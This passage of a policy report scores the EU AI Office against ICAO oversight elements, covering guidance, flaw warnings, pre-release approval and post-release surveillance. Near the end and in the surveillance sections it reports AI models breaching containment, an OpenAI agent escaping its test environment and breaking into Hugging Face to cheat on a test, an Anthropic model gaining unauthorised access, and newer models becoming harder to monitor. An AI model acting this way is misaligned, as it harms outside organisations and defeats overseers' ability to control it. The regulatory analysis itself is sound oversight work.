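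In spring 2026, the EU did not have arrangements ready for one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. Anthropic offered ENISA access, but the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* and an unnamed source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. By early July, ENISA and European authorities had been given restricted access after intense lobbying by Brussels, Euronews reported.

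That access depended on Anthropic's consent. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access for its evaluations, including access to a model's weights. Weights need much stronger protection than a connection to the provider's servers. Evaluators could avoid copying them by working on the provider's computers, but the provider might then be able to watch the evaluators. The Commission can have logging switched off, which reduces that problem but does not settle where the work should take place.

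In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promises to "step up" the EU's capacity to evaluate the most advanced models before release. It expects a new evaluation capacity to start work in 2027 and to support the AI Office by strengthening outside assessment. The Commission's *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026) also schedules secure testing environments for 2027, but these are for cybersecurity uses of AI. They may help a hospital or bank choose a defensive tool without helping the Office judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

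Question 5.3 is not shown, though it is a close call. These plans to expand do not prove that the Office's present tools are inadequate, although they could be read as an admission that it lacks what it needs. In November, according to Uuk, several organisations and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' evaluation results instead of relying on the companies' own declarations, but the signatories may not know what the Office already has. Staffing is different because the Commission had published its own estimate of the need and had not yet met it.

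### Guidance for providers

The Commission has published much more guidance for companies than information about its own methods. Its 2025 guidelines explain who counts as a provider and which models the Act covers. The AI Act Service Desk, a help service with a public list of answers, explains the guidelines in plainer language.

Some of this guidance is precise enough to use without a lawyer. For example, the European Commission says that, as a rough test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

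In another answer, the Commission says that, for now, it treats every version a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. A version released under a new name in 2026 may therefore have until August 2027 to comply if an earlier version from the same run was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the later deadline applies, because companies do not always disclose which training run a release comes from.

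The guidance also narrows the gap under question 1.1, on models that a developer uses only internally. According to the Service Desk, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least if it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. Under a recital of the Act, as the European Commission summarises it, a model with systemic risk counts as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, even if only for internal purposes.

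The recital does not change the verdict on question 1.1. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty, and American developers can use their models internally without putting anything into service in the EU. Readers who think the recital closes the gap can add 20 points to both CE-1 scores.

ICAO says that guidance to industry may include standard formats for documents. The template for the public summary of training content is one such format, and it makes providers' summaries easier to compare. The risk assessment of an advanced model matters more for safety, but the European Commission's July 2026 list of its main guidance included no template for it.

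The Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators, but in June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts how qualified and independent those evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Companies have also argued that many of the Act's technical distinctions are hard to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

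Question 5.4 is nevertheless satisfactory. The guidelines, the template and the Code together cover all the main duties of providers, and the Office keeps adding answers as questions arise. No guidance could settle every case in such a new field. The strongest reason to disagree is that there is no standard for outside evaluators, so a provider that hires one has to guess whether the Office will accept the result. The uncertainty about incidents during testing already counts against the Commission under question 2.2.

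### Warnings about dangerous flaws

An airworthiness directive typically describes an unsafe condition, identifies the aircraft affected and sets out what their operators must do and by when. If inspectors find a dangerous crack in one aircraft, every airline that flies the same type can check for it before it causes a failure.

A similar system would be useful for AI because developers build their models in similar ways. A method of getting around one model's safeguards may work on another. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If their answers point to a common cause, other developers should hear about it.

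Most of the public channels run in the other direction.

| Channel | Sender | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool for AI systems | People and companies | AI Office |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers | AI Office |
| Channel for reporting model providers | Companies that build on their models | AI Office |
| Serious incident reports | Providers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
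| Qualified alerts about systemic risks | Scientific Panel | AI Office |
| Advisories on AI-enabled cyber threats | ENISA | Organisations that need to protect themselves |

Under the European Commission's rules, the panel sends its qualified alerts, which sound most like a warning system, to the Office through a secure interface. ENISA's advisories, planned from the third quarter of 2026, go to outside recipients, but they cover defence against cyberattacks and would not tell a developer that its model might share a flaw that makes it useful for building a biological weapon.

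A Commission order to withdraw a faulty model has the force of an airworthiness directive but binds only one company. The Office could also write to the other providers of advanced models, since there are few of them. The many companies that build products on those models would be much harder to reach without a warning system they already knew about. Such a system would have to be public, and the Commission does not appear to have announced one. Question 5.5 is therefore not satisfactory.

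An AI warning system could not simply copy the aviation one, because describing how to defeat a model's safeguards tells attackers what to try, whereas describing a cracked part does not help anyone damage another aircraft. The Office would need to warn the affected providers privately first, then everyone else once the providers had fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software. This approach would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Promptly warning the companies that use those models might be the only measure left.

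The Commission must also protect business secrets and other confidential information obtained in its proceedings. A short warning could usually leave these out, but a provider might delay it by disputing what counts as confidential, while other companies remained exposed. The Office could avoid that delay by agreeing with providers in advance on what a warning may contain.

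## Approval before a model is released (CE-6)

CE-6 (licensing, certification, authorization and approval obligations) covers the checks an authority makes before a company starts work. For example, an airline cannot carry passengers until its home authority has certified it. Under the AI Act, a company can release a general-purpose model without anyone's approval, so it is debatable whether CE-6 should apply to the AI Office.

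### How an airline gets its certificate

The Chicago Convention requires a certificate of airworthiness for every aircraft on international flights and a licence for its pilots. Annexes to the Convention also require certificates or approvals for airlines, maintenance companies, training schools and international airports. ICAO expects the authority to follow a formal process for each:

1. The company applies and submits its manuals.
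2. Officials review the documents, including the company's procedures and the competence of its key staff.
3. Inspectors visit to check that the company works as its manuals describe.
4. The company corrects any deficiencies or submits a plan for doing so, which the authority has to accept.
5. The authority issues a certificate that states the operating conditions and any limits.

At the fourth step, an authority can certify an airline that still has deficiencies if the authority has accepted a plan to correct them. It keeps the application, inspection reports, corrective plans and evidence of corrections on file so that an auditor can later see why it approved the airline.

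An airline does not need new approval for each flight, but it does for certain matters, such as its training programmes.

### What a provider must do before release

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models do not have to submit anything before release, because the AI Office sees their technical documentation only on request. Signatories of the Code of Practice must complete this documentation before release and keep it for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

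The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers of models with systemic risk to send a notification within two weeks. The notification must show that the model meets the computation threshold, but it doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

Companies reserve computing power before training, so they can often tell early that a model will cross the threshold. The two weeks start then. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the legislators' explanation of this. The European Commission also expects providers of these models to start talking to the AI Office early in development. The Office may therefore know about a model months before its release.

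The Commission's response concerns only the model's classification. The Commission can designate a model that the provider failed to notify it about, and a provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months if there are new reasons. Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for an answer before releasing the model, and it sets no deadline for the Commission to give one.

The provider must also evaluate the model before its first release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the provider's own staff can do this. Signatories to the Code complete a full risk assessment before a release or a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP adds that they must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market.

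### One model under both procedures

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to release its first model with systemic risk on 1 July 2027. The middle column of the table below applies the deadlines in Article 52 and in the Code's safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to confirm a safety framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk, within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical approval process like ICAO's, with invented dates because ICAO's manual does not set a timetable.

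| Date in 2027 | Under the Act and the Code | With an approval process like ICAO's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company reserves computing power and knows that the model will cross the threshold. | The same. |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission. | The company applies for approval. |
| 15 March | Last day to confirm the safety framework. | Officials review the framework and the competence of the people responsible for it. |
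| 22 March | Last day to send the framework to the AI Office. | Officials ask for missing details. |
| 31 May | Training ends. | Training ends. |
| 7–25 June | The company tests the model and decides that its risks are acceptable. | Officials visit and run their own tests. They find that the company tested the model's hacking ability only with its safeguards on. |
| 30 June | The company sends its report on the model to the AI Office. | The company submits a plan to repeat the test. |
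| 1 July | The company releases the model. | The company has to wait. |
| 16 July | The AI Office may or may not have read the report. | Officials accept the new results. |
| 2 August | The model has been on the market for a month. | The authority approves the release but limits the riskiest functions to vetted customers. |

In this example, approval delays the release by 32 days, during which the company corrects a faulty test. If approval were not required, the AI Office could still find the fault in the company's report, but people would already be using the model.

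The Code also guarantees the Office little time to read a company's framework before release. If training is short, a company can confirm its framework two weeks before release and then take five business days to send it, which leaves the Office about a week. A company that has not signed the Code does not have to meet its deadlines, so only the notification deadline applies.

### Five questions about checks before release

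| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 6.1 Is there a documented official check before the activity begins? | Not satisfactory |
| 6.2 Does the authority evaluate what companies submit before release? | Not shown |
| 6.3 Does it inspect or test directly before release? | Not shown |
| 6.4 Must companies resolve deficiencies first? | Not satisfactory |
| 6.5 Does the authority record a decision, with any conditions? | Not satisfactory |

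The low score for CE-6 is 0% and the high score is 40%.

The notification procedure is documented and official, but it checks only which category a model belongs to. An airline could not start flying just by proving that it was large enough to need a certificate. The Act does not require an official to check a model's safety before release, so the Office scores "not satisfactory" on question 6.1. The Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market, but only in urgent cases.

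Question 6.2 is harder to judge. The AI Office should receive a framework and a report from every signatory that releases a model with systemic risk, and its staff may well read them before the release. But the formal requests for information that Mätzler describes do not show whether the Office reviews these documents in time.

Question 6.3 has the same problem. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among the Commission's new powers. A provider might object that the Act does not cover development and testing before a model reaches the market. There is no public record of the Office using this power on an unreleased model, but it could have done so confidentially.

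Under the Code, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the risks again, but the company sets the criteria and judges the result. Its framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decision to go ahead, so a signatory could state that the AI Office has no influence on its releases. The AI Office fails question 6.4 because ICAO requires the authority itself to be satisfied.

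Question 6.5 also fails, because the Act does not provide for a decision on whether a company may release a model. The Commission lists models with systemic risk, but listing a model does not mean that the Commission considers it safe.

### Whether CE-6 applies at all

The strongest reason to mark all five questions "not applicable" is that the EU's legislators chose not to require a licence. The AI Office cannot carry out an approval procedure that does not exist, so its staff could not raise this score however well they worked.

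ICAO has two precedents for activities that do not need a certificate, and they support opposite conclusions. One is accident investigation, where ICAO leaves out both CE-6 and CE-7 (surveillance) because investigators study what went wrong and have no companies to approve or inspect. Treating the AI Office the same way would also leave out surveillance, although supervising providers is the Office's main task.

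Air navigation services, such as air traffic control, are a better precedent. Certification is optional there, so CE-6 covers how the state enforces its safety law, such as the rules on training controllers or on the minimum distance between aircraft on radar. ICAO still expects the state to check compliance because the activity is risky and the law imposes duties.

The same reasoning applies to general-purpose models. Their providers have legal duties, some of which they must carry out before release, and those duties address real risks. CE-6 therefore applies, and the Commission needs a way to make sure providers have complied.

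The precedent does not establish when these checks must happen. An air traffic service runs continuously, so an auditor could accept checks made during operation. But a new model's release is a distinct event, and ICAO defines CE-6 as concerning compliance before an activity starts. Later checks belong to CE-7, so counting them here too would score the same work twice.

The Commission relies on notifications, early talks, companies' own reports and the threat of penalties. According to Uuk, several organisations asked EU leaders in November for the capacity to verify companies' reports because the Commission relies on them.

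A regulator could pass all five questions without issuing licences, so the questions do not simply penalise the EU for not issuing them. For example, the Act could give the AI Office 30 days to review each report on an advanced model, require it to record its conclusion, and allow it to extend the period while the company corrects a serious deficiency. Readers who still consider CE-6 inapplicable can leave out all five questions, which would raise the Commission's total score.

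### The case for requiring approval

Some harm can follow a release immediately, and a recall or a later fine may not undo it. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. The European Commission acknowledges that providers may find it harder to carry out their safety duties after such a release. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, it can cut off access, but by then an attacker may already have used the model to break into a hospital's network.

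Competition discourages voluntary caution. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this "very substantial in a race" where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company had to wait for approval, a careful one would lose less ground to its rivals.

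In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in 2026, Amodei proposes regulating AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. A government agency or authorised private organisations would test each model above a computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse an unsafe release.

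In November, Amodei extended the idea to models that companies use only internally, proposing that governments should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This would help close the gap in the AI Act described under question 1.1. Amodei does not propose halting AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

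Amodei is asking for an approval process that his own company would have to go through. But a large developer can afford that process more easily than a small rival can, so his support does not prove that approval would serve the public.

### The case against requiring approval

An approval requirement that delayed a model's release only in Europe could make Europe less safe from cyberattacks. A state can keep out an unsafe aircraft by refusing to let it use its airspace, but an EU approval requirement would not stop a company from releasing a model in the United States. A criminal abroad could then use that model to attack European networks while the people defending them waited for permission to use it.

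The AI Office also lacks the staff to run an approval system. It can now choose which models to evaluate, but an approval system would oblige it to assess every one. On the middle-case assumptions used under CE-3, evaluating all 20 new models a year would take 1,200 person-weeks, or 45 people, which is more than the whole AI Safety unit. If the Office could evaluate only ten models a year, ten would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the next applicant would wait a year behind them.

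The number of models could also rise sharply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a 2025 statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted that part of the Code. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computation threshold within a few years. They recommended 100 staff for the safety unit even without an approval system.

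Amodei has similar worries about medicines. Approval in the US or EU typically takes seven to eight years, and he expects a surge of AI-designed drugs to "jam or overload" the system unless regulators reform it. An AI regulator that received more models than it could test would face the same problem, though Amodei thinks the risks of AI justify stricter rules.

Tests for dangerous abilities are also immature. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. The Commission still had basic questions about their qualifications, how much access they need, and when a company may redact their reports. An approval based on a poor test could give users false confidence, and a mistaken refusal could keep a useful model off the market.

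This objection is weaker than the other two, because a company that approves its own model relies on the same immature tests and has more reason to interpret the results favourably. Embedded evaluators could also provide part of what ICAO gets from on-site inspection without adding many officials.

The staffing problem depends on how many releases need approval. Requiring approval for every model above the current threshold would probably overwhelm the Office. It would be more realistic to require a short review with a fixed deadline for the few most capable models, starting with those whose weights a company plans to publish. If the Office did not object by the deadline, the company could release the model. This would limit delays, but an understaffed Office might miss the deadline and allow models to be released without review.

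The EU could also license developers instead of individual models, much as an airline's certificate covers many flights. The Office would once review a company's safety framework and staff in depth, then require separate approval only for a model that is a large jump in capability. Neither approach would stop harm from models released outside the EU, so approval would work much better if the United States adopted a similar rule.

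## Surveillance after release (CE-7)

CE-7 (surveillance obligations) covers an authority's ongoing checks on companies that already operate. These checks matter more for AI models than for airlines, because nobody has to approve a model before its release. The Commission has disclosed several of the AI Office's first checks since August 2026, but no plan that connects them.

### What ICAO means by surveillance

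An airline that meets every requirement when it receives its certificate can later fall short, for example by losing its best mechanics. ICAO therefore expects the authority to keep checking without waiting for a problem. The authority first writes a surveillance programme for each area, such as airworthiness or aerodromes, setting out the type, frequency, scope and method of checks. It then draws up a plan for each company. Inspectors must cover everything significant within a fixed period, and their procedures should state the longest interval allowed between checks.

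Inspectors announce some visits and make others without warning. They also read documents, meet managers and analyse safety data. They grade each finding by severity, because the grade determines how the authority follows up and how quickly. Their records include completed checklists, meeting minutes and reports on whether the company carried out its corrective plan.

Some checks respond to an event, such as an accident or a whistle-blower's report. ICAO calls for these as well as planned checks, since an authority that only reacts will miss whatever nobody reports. Suppose ten providers have the same hidden security weakness, and each has a 20% chance of being reported within a year. A purely reactive authority would find two of the ten on average. If it also examined every provider once, with a 60% chance of finding the weakness, its chance of catching each provider's weakness would rise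 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68%, and it would find about seven of the ten on average.

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Is there a documented surveillance programme? | Not shown |
| 7.2 Does each provider have a periodic plan? | Not shown |
| 7.3 Is there a mix of methods, including unannounced checks? | Not shown |
| 7.4 Does the authority grade its findings by severity? | Not shown |
| 7.5 Does the authority supervise the outside experts who act for it? | Not shown |

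Like CE-4, CE-7 has a low score of 0% and a high score of 100%. The Office's actions since August give a better idea of its surveillance than these scores do.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. The date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September, but Euractiv had already reported the requests by then. The Commission confirmed them at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

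The requests had a copyright track and a safety track. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. These companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but the Commission did not name them or say how many. Mills reports more than 30 recipients for safety, security and copyright together, which seems to merge the two groups. The extra questions on systemic risk that Mätzler describes presumably belong to the safety track.

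The number of copyright requests also suggests that the Office supervises more companies than the 30 assumed in the staffing calculation under CE-3. If more than 30 providers had left something undone, the total number of providers must be higher than 30. With 60 providers, checking documents would take another 120 person-weeks a year, raising the middle case from 57 to about 62 people for models alone.

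Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The questions dealt with three subjects:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how providers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. In remarks to the Scientific Panel reported by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen added that this included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
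- **External evaluation.** The Commission wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get and what providers do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Use after release.** Providers had to explain how they monitor what people do with their models.

These are sensible subjects for a first check, and the Office could compare a provider's answers with later ones. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The title probably refers to the first step of a longer procedure. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, as Euractiv explains.

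### Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission made its later requests in response to specific events. By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

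In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed some of the questions. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached its containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

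| Date | Subject of the request | Recipients | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Copyright | More than 30 companies | Missing summaries or unanswered questions |
| 24 August | Security, external evaluation and monitoring of use | Some developers of the most advanced models | A first check, soon after the summer's incidents |
| By 9 October | Attacks on outside organisations | OpenAI and Anthropic | The incidents |
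| November | All breaches of containment, and whether new models are harder to monitor | OpenAI and Anthropic | The incidents and reports about newer models |

In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no public record of a formal evaluation of any model under Article 92 up to that point.

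### Monitoring without a timetable

Article 89 of the AI Act allows the Office to take the actions it needs to monitor whether providers comply, including whether they follow a code of practice. The Office does not have to wait for a complaint or an incident. But Article 89 sets no minimum frequency or scope for these checks, so it permits a surveillance programme without requiring one.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when a provider's answers are insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks (see CE-1). An alert from the Scientific Panel is a particular reason to investigate, and Lawfare describes it as the trigger, but the Commission can also act without one. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

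If OpenAI's or Anthropic's replies leave important gaps, the Commission can evaluate their models to assess compliance. It can also investigate systemic risk even if the replies are complete. Uuk reports that the organisations and researchers who appealed to EU leaders in November wanted evaluations to follow the requests. Four months is a short time to prepare an evaluation, so the lack of a public one does not count against the Office here.

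The lack of a time limit is a more lasting problem. A model that causes no known incident, attracts no complaint and has complete documents could stay on the market for years without an official test. Nothing in Article 92 prevents the Office from testing such models regularly. For example, it could decide in its own programme to investigate the systemic risks of every leading developer's best model at least every two years.

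### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. If its experts need information from a provider for their work, they can ask the Commission to request it, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers took effect. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's experts until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

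There is no public record of an alert since then either. The panel did help write the November questions. At its meeting that month, members also discussed their first work on evaluations and on each of the main kinds of systemic risk. This work could eventually help the Office decide what to check regularly, but it does not replace a plan for regular checks.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office's three reporting channels are open to different people, who are likely to notice different problems.

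| Channel | Who can use it | What they are well placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone, about an AI system that the Office supervises | Harmful or misleading behaviour by a chatbot |
| Channel for companies that build on a model | Those companies, about the model's provider | Missing documentation or an unannounced change in the model |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider | Skipped tests, weak security or an incident the company has not reported |

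The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable for safety, because the Office has no power to inspect premises or interview staff and may have no other independent source on what happens inside a provider. The European Commission promises to treat information from all three channels confidentially, which is essential if people are to risk their jobs by reporting.

An independent researcher can use the complaint tool to report a company's chatbot but not a model itself. This makes little difference when the same company makes both. It matters more if a company publishes a model's weights and leaves others to build products with them, because the Office may not supervise any system that the researcher could report.

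The Commission does not appear to have published how many whistle-blowers' reports it has received or how it chooses which to follow up. Aviation authorities can follow up such reports with unannounced inspections. The Office needs an equivalent, because a formal question about a specific problem may reveal to the provider that someone has reported it. A broader request that covers the same subject among several others would protect the source better.

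### A programme or a single exercise

The August requests could be the start of a surveillance programme. The Office sent them to many companies within a month of gaining its powers, asked about general practices as well as known problems, and added questions for models with systemic risk. It also told the Scientific Panel about its enforcement priorities in November, so it must have discussed its next steps.

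Before enforcement began, Lawfare offered a useful test of the Office's approach. Asking all signatories of the Code of Practice to show how they were meeting their commitments would create a "routine supervisory baseline", while waiting for a specific failure would show that the Office meant to react to problems. The August requests fall between the two, because the copyright questions went to companies that had already failed to do something and the safety questions went only to some developers. All known requests since then have concerned incidents or reported problems.

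On this evidence, the August round is better treated as a single exercise than as part of a programme. Even a second round in 2027 would not prove that a programme exists, because the Office could have decided on each round separately.

A dated document, approved by a senior manager before the next round, would settle question 7.1. It would have to cover the four things ICAO expects:

1. the types of check, such as requests for information, model tests and meetings;
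2. how often the Office makes each check, with a longest permitted interval;
3. which of the provider's duties each check covers;
4. the method, from the first contact with the provider to the closing of any deficiency.

For question 7.2, the document would need an annex listing the next checks due for each provider. The Commission could publish the programme but keep the annex secret, since a provider that knew the test dates could prepare for them. At the end of each year, it could publish how many checks it had planned and how many it had carried out.

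The closest public equivalent to such a document is a general description. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official told Soares (2026) that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers while monitoring the market and the concerns of national regulators and citizens. The official gave no frequency or method. The Office may have an internal programme, so questions 7.1 and 7.2 are scored "not shown".

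The Office is also still working out how to use embedded evaluators, a promising kind of check. For its January 2027 workshop on the subject, it has asked whether their presence should be continuous, for a fixed term or periodic (European Commission, November 2026). Continuous access would give far more insight than an annual questionnaire and make it harder for a company to tidy up before an inspection.

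### Checks without warning

The Office already uses more than one method of surveillance, by reading documents, meeting with providers and collecting reports from outsiders. Under question 7.3, it is unclear whether the Office also checks anything without warning.

A formal evaluation cannot be a surprise, because the Commission has to ask the provider for access and the provider has time to arrange it. But officials can test a released model without the provider's knowledge by opening an ordinary customer account. If the provider has reported that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, officials can send it 200 such requests and expect it to comply with about two. If it complies with twenty, they have a good reason to open a formal evaluation.

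This method would not reveal how well a company guards its data centres or contains a model during tests. For those, the Office would need to make unannounced visits, which the Act does not allow. Question 7.3 is not shown, because an outsider cannot know whether officials have tested models through customer accounts. A strict reader could fail the Office on this question because it cannot make unannounced visits, which would reduce the high score for CE-7 to 80%, but that missing power already counts against the Commission under question 1.3.

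### Grading what the Office finds

A provider that publishes its training summary a month late and one whose test environment has an open connection to the internet may both be in breach of the Act, but an authority should not give them the same deadline. ICAO wants inspectors to grade each finding when they make it, so that the response does not depend on which official handles the case or how much press coverage it gets.

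The Commission does not appear to have published a scale for rating how serious a breach is. The Act's tools, from a request for information to an order to withdraw a model, let it respond more strongly to a serious breach, but officials cannot tell from these tools which breaches are serious. The quick attention to OpenAI and Anthropic does not prove that the Office grades its findings, because any regulator would have asked questions after such well-known incidents. A scale could exist in an internal manual, so question 7.4 is scored as "not shown".

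The records may also be inadequate. Formal requests leave a written record, but the Commission has relied heavily on informal dialogue, both before August and since. ICAO expects minutes of surveillance meetings. Without them, a new official could not tell what a provider had promised a year earlier.

### Lighter scrutiny for signatories

The Commission promises to trust signatories of the Code of Practice more, while other providers face the extra questions described under CE-2. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed. According to Soares, X signed only the safety and security chapter.

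This looks similar to ICAO's approach, which lets a state that uses a risk-based method check some operators more often than others, depending on what it knows about each. But the two policies differ in what a company has to do to earn lighter treatment.

| | ICAO's risk-based surveillance | The Commission's policy on the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for fewer checks | Information about the company's risks | The company's signature |
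| What the authority must still check | All significant aspects, within a defined period | No published minimum |

There is a good argument for the Commission's policy. Signatories of the safety chapter already have to send the Office their frameworks and model reports, so the Office needs to request less from them. The Code also gives officials a common list of measures to check. A company that uses its own methods makes more work for officials, so it is reasonable to ask it for a fuller explanation.

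But the Office still needs to know whether companies that sign the Code follow it. Both companies that the Commission has questioned about the 2026 incidents had signed the whole Code. They also build some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. This suggests that capability is a better guide to risk than a signature, not that signing made the companies less careful. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its few staff on the small number of providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

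The Office could keep its promise to signatories and still follow ICAO's approach if signing shortened each check but did not change how often checks took place. For example, it could check every provider of models with systemic risk once a year, using a shorter questionnaire for signatories. It could halve the interval after a serious incident and extend it to 18 months after two checks without a serious finding. A signatory with a recent serious incident would then be checked more often than a non-signatory with a clean record.

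In practice, the Commission has not treated the Code as a reason to exempt anyone from questions. A greater risk may be its decision to send the first safety questions only to some developers because it was already in close dialogue with others. That saves time if officials obtained the same information in their meetings. If they did not, a company could avoid formal questions by being friendly and available. A written plan for every provider would make such an omission easy to spot.

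### Supervising the outside experts

ICAO's definition of surveillance includes the people an authority appoints to act for it. For example, many states rely on designated doctors to certify that pilots are fit to fly. Even if the authority checked a doctor's qualifications years earlier, it still has to notice if that doctor approves everyone.

Before starting work, experts who evaluate models for the AI Office have to declare their interests, and the members of the Scientific Panel each signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment, according to the European Commission. Panel members serve renewable 24-month terms, so the Commission can review their work when a term ends.

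None of this shows whether anyone at the Office checks an expert's work while it is under way. An official could repeat a sample of the expert's tests, say ten out of 100, or give the same model to two experts without telling either about the other. Such checks take little effort compared with the harm a wrong conclusion about a dangerous model could cause. The Commission can require them in its contracts, but these are not usually public, so question 7.5 is scored as "not shown".

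Embedded evaluators would raise the same issue. If a provider chose and paid them, they would not be acting for the authority, so ICAO's requirement would not strictly apply. But if the Office relied on their reports instead of doing its own tests, they would in effect be doing its work. The Office has asked the experts it is inviting to the January workshop who could grade such evaluators, and has suggested a regulator like itself as one possibility. It has also raised the idea of rotating evaluators so that nobody stays at one company long enough to lose their independence.

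## Resolving safety issues (CE-8)

CE-8 covers what an authority does after it learns of a problem. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into another company's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission has questioned both companies, but there is no public record that it has accepted a corrective plan from either.

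### From a problem to a closed file

ICAO expects an authority to follow a documented process, which its manual describes in some detail:

1. The authority identifies a problem from its own checks, reported events, negative trends or an accident investigation.
2. It promptly tells the company what is deficient.
3. It sets a deadline for a corrective plan.
4. It checks that the proposed corrections and dates are suitable, then formally accepts the plan.
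5. It verifies that the company has carried out the plan.
6. If the company misses its deadlines, the authority takes progressively stronger measures, such as limits on operations, suspension or fines.
7. It records progress until the company has solved the problem.

The measures should match the risk, and ICAO suggests extra inspections where the same problem keeps coming back.

| Question | Verdict |
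|---|---|
| 8.1 Is reporting mandatory, and does the authority keep the reports in a common database? | Not shown |
| 8.2 Does it notify companies of deficiencies and set deadlines? | Not shown |
| 8.3 Does it accept corrective plans and verify the corrections? | Not shown |
| 8.4 Does it use a graduated enforcement policy? | Satisfactory |
| 8.5 Does it record progress until closure, including on investigators' recommendations? | Not shown |

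The low score for CE-8 is 20% and the high score is 100%.

### What happened in July

The OpenAI incident lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. During an internal test, an agent got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that it broke in to cheat on the test. OpenAI did not notice for days.

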